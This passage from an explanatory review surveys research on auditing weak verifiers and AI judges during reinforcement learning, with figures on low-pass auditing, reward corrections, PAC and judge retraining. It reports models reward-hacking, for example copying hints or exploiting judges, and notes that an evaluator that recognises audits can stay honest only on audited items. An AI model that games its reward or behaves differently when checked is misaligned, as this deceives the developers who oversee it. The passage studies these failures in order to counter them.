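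Li and colleagues then compared low-pass auditing with two methods based on inverse-probability weighting, in which each audited item also stands in for unaudited ones. One changes the rewards of individual responses. A pass earns 1.2 here and the reflected penalty is −0.8, so a caught hack receives:

1.2 + (−0.8 − 1.2) ÷ 0.28 ≈ −5.94

A hack has a 28% chance of being caught, so its reward averages −0.8, the same as in a full audit. The other method leaves the rewards unchanged. It calculates how an audit would change a whole group's advantages, then divides that change by the group's audit probability.

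Both methods reduced hacking to about 2% or less, but they left the model less accurate than low-pass auditing did. With low-pass auditing, the model answered 6.1 to 11.8 percentage points more new problems correctly than with the reward correction, and 8.0 to 11.5 points more than with the group correction. In two of the three runs, it answered about 52% of new problems correctly with low-pass auditing, compared with 41% and 45% with the reward correction.

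Both corrections are designed to match the effect of a full audit on average, and a full audit came within about two points of low-pass auditing in every run. That target was therefore sound, and the gap came from the randomness of the corrections and the way they distributed the audits. Li and colleagues did not identify which part of the randomness caused the harm.

In one run, giving groups with fewer passes a higher audit probability improved the group correction by 6.8 points, to within about a point of low-pass auditing. That run used 1,498 audits for training, but choosing the probabilities had taken another 5,250 verified labels.

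Low-pass auditing is biased because it can leave groups with many passes completely unaudited. This bias would be a serious problem for estimating average accuracy. In training, however, low-pass auditing discouraged hacks more consistently and matched the accuracy of a full audit while using only 28% of the labels.

The reward correction also works badly with GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation. Suppose a group of eight responses has four hacks and four failures, and an audit catches one of the hacks. Its reward of −5.94 lowers the average so much that the three uncaught hacks each get an advantage of +0.59. The caught hack's advantage is −2.42, and no penalty could push it below −2.47 in a group of eight. Li and colleagues therefore ran this method without the division. When they restored it in one run, 19% of late responses were hacks.

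The accuracy loss may depend on the task. On LeetCode, the group correction showed no detectable loss, although accuracy barely changed even when hacking was widespread. The correction suppressed hacking in two runs and left 3.4% hacks in the third.

### Did the unaudited feedback help?

Li and colleagues came close to testing audits alone, the comparison missing from Ghasemi and Crowley's results. In Countdown-Code, they trained on the groups that low-pass auditing selected and discarded the rest. In one run, this suppressed hacking and matched low-pass auditing's accuracy during training. But the model's responses grew much longer, and 34% of its responses to new problems gave no answer, almost always because they reached the length limit. The unaudited groups did help, mainly by keeping responses from growing so long.

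Another run suggests that many of the audits in low-pass auditing are unnecessary. A selection rule given the true labels in advance matched low-pass auditing's results with 648 audits instead of 1,403, mainly by skipping groups where an audit would have changed nothing. Real developers don't have these labels in advance, but better predictions of where the hacks are could help them avoid some of the unnecessary audits.

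### Estimating an update or changing a habit

The group correction comes from the blog post *Audit the group, not the patch* (Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman, 2026). According to Li and colleagues, that work used a fixed set of attempts by coding agents to study how to estimate the training signal of a full test suite from partial audits. It did not train a model. Its method favours groups with more passes to reduce the variance of the estimate, which is the opposite of low-pass auditing.

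The two rules serve different aims. For an estimate, an unaudited group matters if auditing it could have changed the result a lot. Auditing a group with ten passes could change the estimate more than auditing a group with one, because any of the ten could be false. A developer who wants to stop hacking cares more about how strongly training will reinforce an undetected hack, and the reinforcement is strongest when few other responses in the group pass.

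The aims don't always conflict. When Li and colleagues chose audit probabilities to reduce the variance of the group correction in Countdown-Code, the best probabilities fell as the number of passes rose. Which groups contribute most to the variance depends on how common hacks are at each pass count, the cost of an audit, and the reward a caught hack receives.

### Pushing directly against hacks

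A developer could also leave the rewards unchanged and add a separate correction to each training update. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) work out what audits would have to supply for this to work. They first use a version of the two-world argument to prove that no method using only the training record can guarantee fewer hacks without losing right answers.

Audits show which changes to the model make hacks more likely, and the correction moves the model in the opposite direction. Because hacks and right answers depend on the same parameters, the correction can also make right answers rarer.

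*Projected audit correction* (PAC) removes the part of the correction that would change the overall acceptance rate. Suppose the verifier accepts 70% of responses, with hacks making up 40% of all responses and right answers 30%. If the correction lowers hacks to 35% while acceptance stays at 70%, right answers must rise to 35%. This assumes the verifier accepts every right answer. If it rejected some, the total number of right answers could fall even as the number of accepted ones rose.

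The guarantee has three main requirements:

- The audits cover all the hacks the model produces. Partial coverage can be enough if pushing against the audited hacks also pushes against the rest.
- The correction is stronger than the pressure towards hacks from the weak verifier's rewards.
- Both of these remain true as the model changes.

If they hold, the share of hacks among accepted responses eventually falls to at most:

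D ÷ (4 × λ × κ)

Here D is the maximum pressure towards hacks during training, λ is the strength of the correction, and κ measures how effectively the correction's direction reduces hacks. For a given D and κ, doubling λ halves the limit. The theory assumes perfectly smooth training without random error, so real training may not meet the limit.

Moya and colleagues tested PAC on Qwen2-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model. Each prompt gave six digits and a rule for replacing each one with a pair of digits, so the correct answer had 12 digits. The weak verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt also included a hint, which was an answer with the last two digits right and at least one of the first ten wrong. Copying the hint was therefore a hack, because it passed the weak verifier with a wrong answer.

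The researchers first trained the model on a mixture of right answers, copied hints and answers that the verifier would reject. They then ran 20 rounds of GRPO with 16 responses each, auditing every accepted response independently with a fixed probability. These are averages over five runs on new prompts:

| Method | Accepted responses audited | Right answers | Hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | – | 30.5% | 39.1% |
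| GRPO alone | 0% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| PAC | 100% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| PAC | 25% | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| Correction without projection | 100% | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Correction without projection | 25% | 96.1% | 3.4% |

GRPO alone raised acceptance to 99.4% while almost eliminating correct answers. PAC reversed this with an average of only 72 audits per run at the 25% rate. But this behavior was easy to correct because the model had already learned both to solve the task and to copy the hint, so the audits mainly had to change which one it did.

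The projection sped up learning but made the final results slightly worse. With full auditing, PAC reached 85% accuracy after five rounds, compared with 66% for the unprojected correction.

PAC did badly in Countdown-Code. When Li and colleagues audited 28% of passes, 65% of responses late in training were hacks with the projection, compared with 15% without it. PAC leaves the weak reward in place, so every update still reinforces hacks, and the projection prevents the correction from directly opposing that reward. This result comes from a single run, and Li and colleagues used an adapted version of PAC because the original had ruined the model in one training step. Even so, the projection did not improve the final result in either experiment.

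### Retraining the evaluator

These methods leave the weak verifier unchanged, so it still accepts the same hacks after training. When the evaluator is a language model, verified labels can improve it, which also changes its judgments of unaudited responses.

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) used audits to train language models on two tasks that no program can check. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for AI alignment experiments. A copy of each model judged its outputs. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1 or 4.5, stood in for a human expert and gave written feedback and a score.

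The most successful method first fine-tunes the judge to reproduce the expert's feedback and scores, then trains the writing model on the judge's scores. After a few hundred steps, it collects new expert feedback on the model's latest work, updates the judge and continues training the model.

Ye and Benton measured success against training directly on the expert's scores, which used on the order of 100,000 expert judgments and raised those scores by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. The table shows how much of that improvement each method achieved, and how many times fewer expert judgments it used:

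| Method | Stories, Qwen3-8B | Research plans, Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original judge, stopped when expert scores fell | 8% | 39% |
| Better instructions for the judge | up to 35%, 50 times fewer | about 35%, 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned judge | about 80%, up to 20 times fewer | – |
| Fine-tuned judge | 100%, 3 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |

Rewriting the judge's instructions helped with stories but was no better than the original judge for research plans. Fine-tuning worked on both tasks.

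A judge trained on the same number of expert scores, but without the written feedback explaining them, failed much sooner. The writing model learned to exploit it within 200 steps of every update. Written feedback is therefore a practical advantage of expert audits over a test suite that only returns a pass or a fail.

Choosing which items the expert should judge did not clearly beat picking them at random. Ye and Benton tried samples on which the judge's scores varied most and samples on which the judge disagreed most with the expert. They tested this only for writing better instructions from a handful of examples, so selection might still help with fine-tuning.

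Even the reduced number of judgments would take an expert a long time. Matching full performance on stories took 20,000 expert judgments to start and 10,000 more at each update. At ten minutes each, the first 20,000 would take a person about 3,300 hours. For research plans, 3,000 judgments to start and 1,500 more per update were enough. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and human experts may be less consistent than an AI model.

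### Larger models and unfamiliar hacks

The models in the hacking experiments had between 0.5 and 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest language models have. The researchers also knew what the main hack was and had a strong verifier that caught it. They did not have to discover an unfamiliar hack or deal with several unrelated ones at once.

Low-pass auditing could be slow to find a hack that appears mostly among right answers. For example, a model might solve a problem in 12 of 16 attempts and hack the other four. All 16 would pass the weak verifier, so this group would be among the last audited. Training would not reinforce the hacks in this group, because all its advantages are zero, but it would reinforce them slightly in similar groups where one or two attempts failed.

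Starting audits late also made hacking harder to remove. In a LeetCode run that began 40 steps further into unaudited training, low-pass auditing with a 20% budget still left 31% hacks, compared with less than 0.3% from the earlier starting point. The main runs lasted only 40 steps, too short to show whether hacking would eventually return, as it did with the heavier penalty.

A developer can partly predict whether a budget will be enough by adding up the advantages of the hacks, as in the example with four groups. When Li and colleagues did this on about 1,000 prompts at each starting point, the sign of the total correctly predicted whether hacking would persist in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 whose predictions they had recorded in advance. The size of the total was less useful, because a method with a more negative total than low-pass auditing suppressed hacking less well. The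 forecast also requires a lot of checking. One set of 1,000 Countdown-Code prompts had 5,250 passes to check, nearly four times as many as low-pass auditing checked in a whole training run.

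## What if the audit is wrong, predictable or unavailable?

The hacking experiments used a strong verifier that could check any response, and treated its results as correct. Human experts make mistakes, can't judge every kind of item, and may finish their work after the model has changed. More audits solve only some of these problems.

### Random mistakes

Suppose expert auditors correctly judge 90% of good answers and 90% of bad ones, and their mistakes are unrelated to the evaluators'. An evaluator that is right 60% of the time will match the audits 58% of the time (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1), and one that is right 40% of the time will match 42%. The audits still rank the two correctly, but the gap shrinks from 20 points to 16. The number of audits needed to detect a gap is inversely proportional to the gap's square, so the 150 calculated earlier from Hoeffding's inequality becomes about 235.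 If the auditors are right only 70% of the time, it becomes about 940.

Ghasemi and Crowley's guarantee for CESA-LinUCB allows for audits that are sometimes wrong. The number of audits grows in proportion to 1/γ², where γ is the audits' margin over chance. When they added noise to the audits in their earlier simulations, ESA's latent regret rose steadily but still grew more slowly than the number of rounds.

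Auditors' random mistakes bias an estimate of accuracy. If 80% of a model's answers are right, auditors who are right 90% of the time will mark only 74% as right. Choi and colleagues correct for this as they do for an AI judge, using the auditors' sensitivity and specificity. Here both are 0.90, so the corrected estimate is (0.74 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 80%. The division also magnifies sampling error, so it takes about 188 of these audits to match the precision of 100 perfect ones.

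The developer has to estimate the auditors' error rates, for example by using answers whose correctness a panel has settled. With 100 right and 100 wrong answers, uncertainty about the auditors' error rates alone leaves a standard error of about 3.1 points, which auditing more of the model's answers can't reduce.

Without any settled answers, a single human label per answer can't determine the model's accuracy. If auditors mark 74% of answers as right, all of these explanations fit equally well:

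| Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Model's true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 74% |
| 90% | 10% | 80% |
| 100% | 35% | 60% |

Choi and colleagues recommend repeated labels or expert adjudication. Two labels per answer are not enough in general, because they give only two figures (how often both auditors approve and how often they split) from which to estimate three unknowns. Three labels can be enough if the auditors err independently, have the same error rates and do better than chance. Frequent disagreement between auditors suggests that random mistakes are common, but auditors who agree may still be making the same mistakes.

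### Mistakes that auditors and evaluators share

Suppose an auditor is wrong about 20 of 100 answers. Evaluator A is wrong about the same 20, while Evaluator B is wrong about 10 others. A agrees with the auditor on all 100 answers and B on only 70, although B makes half as many errors. More audits from this auditor would make the developer more confident in choosing A.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, work out how a shared bias distorts the measured improvement of a model in training. Let λ be the fraction of the judge's bias that the audit shares, so λ is 0 for an audit with unrelated errors and 1 for the same judge used in the same way. If the rest of the audit's error averages zero, then:

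error in the measured gain = λ × (judge's bias after training − judge's bias before)

For example, suppose training improves a model's true accuracy by 5 points, while the judge's overestimate grows from 10 points to 30. An audit with λ = 0.5 will show a gain of 5 + 0.5 × 20 = 15 points, three times the real one. If the judge's overestimate had stayed at 10 points, both audited scores would have been 5 points too high, but the gain between them would have been correct.

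Zhou's experiment makes it possible to estimate λ for some real judges. He had other models judge the self-trained model's answers from before and after its training. The table covers the mildest of his three main runs. It uses his error rates and the model's average accuracy to calculate what each judge would have reported:

| Used as the audit | Approved before | Approved after | Apparent gain | Implied λ |
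|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training judge (Qwen3 4B) | 72% | 92% | +20 points | 1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 66% | 85% | +19 points | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 65% | 80% | +15 points | 0.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 81% | 93% | +12 points | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% | 58% | +5 points | 0.3 |
| True answers | 21% | 20% | −1 point | 0 |

Every AI judge would have reported progress where there was none. Judges from other companies shared some of the bias, though less of it. Requiring Qwen, Gemma and Llama all to approve an answer didn't solve the problem either, because all three still accepted 55% of the wrong answers after training. They all accepted 255 answers that they had not all accepted before training, including 117 that none of them had accepted.

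Chen and colleagues point out that estimating λ requires a reference whose errors are unrelated to the judge's bias. This could be a program that tests the property, a fixed set of labelled items, or an expert panel whose agreement the developer has measured. A few such checks are worth having even if most audits come from a cheaper source. If the cheaper audits show a gain that the independent checks don't, the cheaper audits probably share the judge's bias.

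Changing how an AI auditor works can also make its errors more independent. Zhou told an AI judge to recompute each answer and reject it if unsure, but the judge still approved 71.9% of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the proposed one, it approved only 1.2%. The judge could solve the problems, but seeing the proposed answers had influenced its calculations.

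### Items that no audit covers

In Ghasemi and Crowley's grid simulation, audits caught the biased 80% of evaluators because they lied about lava as well as the candy square, which they scored at 10. If they had lied only about the candy, no audit would have exposed them, because their scores for lava would have been as accurate as the honest evaluators'. The weights would never have changed, and the candy square would have kept a score of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−0.1), or about 8, when its true value was −0.1. Audits could even make the result worse if the honest evaluators' scores for lava were slightly noisier than the liars', because each audit would then move weight towards the liars.

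The two-world argument applies in full to any region without audits, however many audits there are elsewhere. Suppose a developer can audit 90% of a model's answers, and 80% of those are right. If nobody can check the other 10%, the model's overall accuracy could be anywhere from 72%, if all of the uncheckable answers are wrong, to 82%, if all of them are right. Auditing more of the checkable answers can't narrow this range. Choi and colleagues use bounds like these to show what the revealed labels establish on their own.

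The developer can see from the audit log which kinds of item have no audits, if the kinds are defined finely enough. The best remedy is to give every kind some chance of an audit. Where that is impossible, the developer can report the range or leave those items out of training. Otherwise, the developer has to assume that evaluators who are honest about one subject are honest about another.

### Do biased evaluators have to become honest?

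Ghasemi and Crowley's theorem limits how biased an evaluator can be under ESA without losing influence. If an audit is off by σ on average, an honest evaluator's score differs from it by σ on average. An evaluator with an average bias of δ differs by at least δ − σ, so it can do as well as the honest one only if δ ≤ 2σ.

This argument requires the evaluator to have the same bias on audited items as on other items. ESA draws each audit at random after the scores are in, so the evaluators can't know which scores will be audited. If an evaluator can recognise audits, it can defeat them by being honest on those items and dishonest on the rest. The audits must also be right on average and cover the same kinds of items as the feedback, though in the grid simulation they did not cover the same kinds.

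Even when audits are unpredictable and cover every kind of item, an evaluator can lie badly about a small share of items and still have a low average error. The proof assumes that honest evaluators make no errors, but real ones do. Suppose honest evaluators differ from the audits by 0.15 on average, while a more precise but dishonest one differs by only 0.10 when it tells the truth. If the dishonest evaluator is wrong by a full point on 5% of the items, its average error is 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.145. It would keep slightly more weight than an honest evaluator, even if those 5% were all the drug questions. A separate trust score for drug questions would expose it once enough of them had been audited.

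### How random checks change incentives

The idea that a chance of being caught can deter misconduct comes from economics. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, apply it to a pair of models, a solver that does the work and an auditor that decides whether to check it. Good behavior pays for the solver if this margin is positive:

deterrence margin = audit probability × (reward for good work − reward when caught) − gain from misbehaving

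Suppose good work earns a reward of 1, getting caught brings a penalty of 1 (a reward of -1), and misbehaving gains an extra 0.2 whether or not it is caught. The difference between the two rewards is 2, so audits deter misbehavior if their probability is above 0.2 / 2, or 10%. If the developer can audit only 5% of the work, the penalty has to rise from 1 to more than 3.

When the auditor also responds to rewards, heavier penalties stop working as expected. The auditor gains by checking only if misbehavior is common enough:

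auditing margin = reward for a catch − cost of an audit − share of good work × (reward for a catch + penalty for a false alarm)

If these amounts are 1, 0.1 and 0.5, the auditor no longer gains by auditing once more than 60% of the work is good. The auditor then checks less, and the solver gains by misbehaving again. Neither side gains by changing only when 60% of the work is good and 10% is audited. Doubling the difference between the solver's two rewards halves that audit rate but leaves good work at 60%. Cutting the penalty for false alarms to 0.1 would raise the share of good work to 82%.

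This balance isn't stable in training, so Agarwal and colleagues changed the rewards as the models learned. They trained a solver to write a program or decline, and an auditor to write a test that would expose a bug. After each round, an algorithm chose one of eight reward schemes based on how well earlier choices had worked. The share of responses with wrong programs fell from 61.9% to 28.6% over 80 rounds, but stayed near 60% with fixed rewards.

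On a new set of 400 problems, 57% of the solver's responses were wrong programs, compared with 84% under a simple fixed reward. But the solver also declined far more often and solved fewer problems overall. Each method had only one run. Real tests also checked every program during training, so the experiment supports adjusting rewards but doesn't show that occasional audits are enough. A developer who fixes the audit probability in advance avoids the auditor's half of the problem.

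For human evaluators, the evidence from classrooms is more direct. Under the simpler scheme that Gao and colleagues studied, which pays students a flat reward unless a teaching assistant checks their grading, careful grading is the best choice, whatever other students do, once the probability of a check reaches:

effort of careful grading ÷ (reward for careful grading when checked − reward for a shortcut when checked)

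If the extra effort of careful grading is equivalent to 0.1 points, and a check awards 0.8 points for careful grading and 0.3 for grading by length, the chance of a check must be at least 20% to make careful grading worthwhile. Doubling the rewards would halve that minimum, and this costs no money when the rewards are marks or badges.

The formula also helps explain why rewarding agreement between students can make things worse. Suppose unchecked students earn 1 point for matching a classmate, everyone else grades by length, and a careful grader would match them only half the time. When there is no check, a careful grader now earns 0.5 points less on average than someone who grades by length, in addition to spending the effort. The minimum probability of a check needed to make careful grading worthwhile rises from 20% to 60%.

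Gao and colleagues report that a flat-reward scheme worked well over three years in a large class. In *Mechanical TA 2* (2021), a later peer-grading system, teaching assistants regrade a sample of assignments and then mark the students' reviews out of ten. The sample is random by default, but the assistants can add checks when reviewers disagree or to check particular reviewers.

*Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (2019) shows that spot checks can deter careless work with fewer checks if their probability varies with the grades students report instead of being fixed, while honesty remains the best choice. The scheme assumes that its designer already knows how common each grade is.

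Students and paid workers can respond to the threat of an audit, but an AI evaluator with fixed parameters can't. Audits deter an AI evaluator from judging badly only if their results are used to train it.

### When the model changes after the audit

A fixed evaluator's reliability can change as the model it evaluates is trained. Zhou kept judges of three sizes fixed and measured how often they approved wrong answers from models trained to get their approval. The rate rose from 65% to 89% for the smallest judge, from 44% to 93% for the middle one, and from 60% to 89% for the largest. An audit at the start of training would have found the middle judge the least likely to approve wrong answers, but by the end it was the most likely to.

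The timing is hard to predict from other runs. When Zhou repeated the training with a Gemma model, the judge's false approvals rose sharply in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two.

A developer can either give old audits less weight or pay for new ones. Suppose an evaluator's accuracy falls steadily from 90% to 60% over 600 audits, and the developer wants to know its accuracy now:

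| Method | Average overestimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Count all 600 audits equally | 15 points | 1.7 points |
| Reduce each audit's weight by 2% whenever a new one arrives | 2.5 points | 4.9 points |
| Reduce it by 10% instead | 0.5 points | 11 points |
| Run 100 new audits on the current model's outputs | 0 | 4.9 points |

When accuracy changes slowly, the 2% discount works almost as well as 100 new audits and requires no extra audits. It does much worse after a sudden change. If accuracy had dropped from 90% to 60% all at once, the discounted estimate would still be 11 points too high after 50 more audits, which would take 1,000 rounds with 5% of rounds audited. Discounting therefore suits gradual training, but new audits are better after a known sudden change, such as a new version of the model.

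Ghasemi and Crowley say that trust must adapt because evaluators can drift, but ESA's formula multiplies together the penalties from every audit so far, so the oldest audits count as much as the newest. If one evaluator does better than another for 400 audits, then worse by the same margin, it keeps the larger weight for another 400. CESA-LinUCB's trust scores do adapt, because each audit moves them by a fixed step and older audits gradually lose influence. However, its guarantee doesn't cover cases where the contexts in which an evaluator is reliable change over time.

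A verified label doesn't go out of date. If a developer retrains the evaluator or changes its instructions, they can run the new version on the stored items and compare its verdicts with the old labels, without new audits. But if the model being trained changes, its outputs may no longer resemble the stored items, and only new audits can fix that. When both change, scores from different rounds aren't comparable either, because a rising score may only mean that the new evaluator is more lenient.

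### When an expert can only rule answers out

Some questions are too broad for any one expert to answer. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but can often rule out heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from such judgments.

Each question has K possible answers, and each answer belongs to one expert's field. The developer picks an answer at random and asks the expert in that field whether it is correct. If the expert says yes, the developer has an ordinary verified label. Otherwise, the developer has ruled out one answer, chosen at random from the K − 1 wrong ones.

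A model that is right will never have chosen the ruled-out answer, while one that is wrong will have chosen it with probability 1/(K − 1). If q is the share of questions on which the model avoids the ruled-out answer, then:

accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

With four options and q = 90%, we can calculate that the accuracy is 3 × 0.90 − 2 = 70% without knowing the right answer to any of these questions.

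The cost is a larger number of labels. Matching the precision of one ordinary label takes this many ruled-out answers, where A is the model's accuracy:

1 + (K − 2) ÷ A

For a model that is right 80% of the time on questions with four options, it takes 3.5 ruled-out answers to match one ordinary label. Estimating the model's accuracy to within 5 points would therefore take about 875 ruled-out answers instead of 250 ordinary labels. With 16 options and an accuracy of 20%, it takes 71 ruled-out answers to match one ordinary label.

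Yin and colleagues also combine ordinary labels with ruled-out answers, giving more weight to whichever estimate is more precise. On medical exam questions, 300 ordinary labels gave a standard error of about 1.5 points. Adding three ruled-out answers for each ordinary label reduced it to 1.1. When the task was to assign Japanese financial reports to one of 16 industries, ruled-out answers alone gave an estimate of 11% with a standard error of 16 points, which is close to useless. A larger version of the dataset reduced the standard error to about six points.

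The method is very sensitive to experts' mistakes when there are many options. Suppose a model is 70% accurate and 1% of the answers that experts rule out are correct. With four options, the formula estimates the model's accuracy at about 68%. With 16, the estimate falls to about 60%, because the formula multiplies any error in q by 15. Yin and colleagues created their labels from known answers, so their experiments don't measure how often real specialists would make this mistake.

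The same formula works for an evaluator that picks an answer to each question, so a trust score can also be based on ruled-out answers. On four-option questions, two evaluators with accuracies of 85% and 30% would avoid the ruled-out answer 95% and 77% of the time. Because this gap is smaller, it takes more labels to tell the evaluators apart, but their ranking is the same. Open-ended work is harder to fit into this format, though Yin and colleagues suggest that the format can suit tasks like debugging, where engineers can each confirm that a fault isn't in their own component.

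### From easy items to hard ones

Zhou's results show two ways a developer can go wrong if experts can verify only the easier items and the developer assumes that evaluators are equally reliable on harder ones.

A judge overstates a model's accuracy by approving wrong answers, so the overstatement can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong. When Zhou let his model reason step by step, it was right about 84% of the time, and the judge overstated its accuracy by 9 points after training. When he suppressed the reasoning, accuracy was about 20% and the overstatement was 74 points. An audit of the model with reasoning would have found a small overstatement only because there were few wrong answers to approve.

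Error rates, which a careful developer would compare instead, also changed. The judge approved 54% of wrong answers in the easier case and 91% in the harder one. Applying the 54% rate to the harder case would predict an overstatement of at most 43 points. The comparison is rough because the two cases used different questions and the easier one had a single run.

Harder questions don't always cause this. Before any training on the judge's verdicts, the model got 64% of difficult competition problems right when allowed to reason, and the judge overstated the model's accuracy by 9 points. On school problems with reasoning suppressed, also before training, the judge overstated it by 51 points. How often the model fails seems to matter more than how difficult the questions look.

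A remedy that works on easy items can also stop working on hard ones. A judge that solves each problem independently and approves only matching answers can't approve a wrong answer more often than it gets the problem wrong itself. That limit is 7% if the judge solves 93% of the problems, but it rises to 60% if the judge solves only 40%, which offers little protection.

Zhou saw this when judges chose the best of 16 programs for each task. When judges wrote their own solutions first, an 8-billion-parameter judge's overstatement fell from 38 points to 23, but a 1.7-billion-parameter judge's rose from 59 to 64 because most of its solutions were wrong.

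A developer can at least test the assumption on items that are hard but still verifiable. They can divide these items into levels of difficulty, learn trust scores on all but the hardest level, and check whether the scores predict reliability on the hardest. If an evaluator is right 95% of the time on the easiest level, 90% on the next and 60% on the hardest, audits of the easier items would have badly overstated its reliability on the hardest ones. If the predictions hold, that supports trusting the evaluator on items of similar difficulty, but it could still fail on items too hard for anyone to check. For those items, the developer needs experts who can rule out some answers, or outcomes that eventually reveal the truth.
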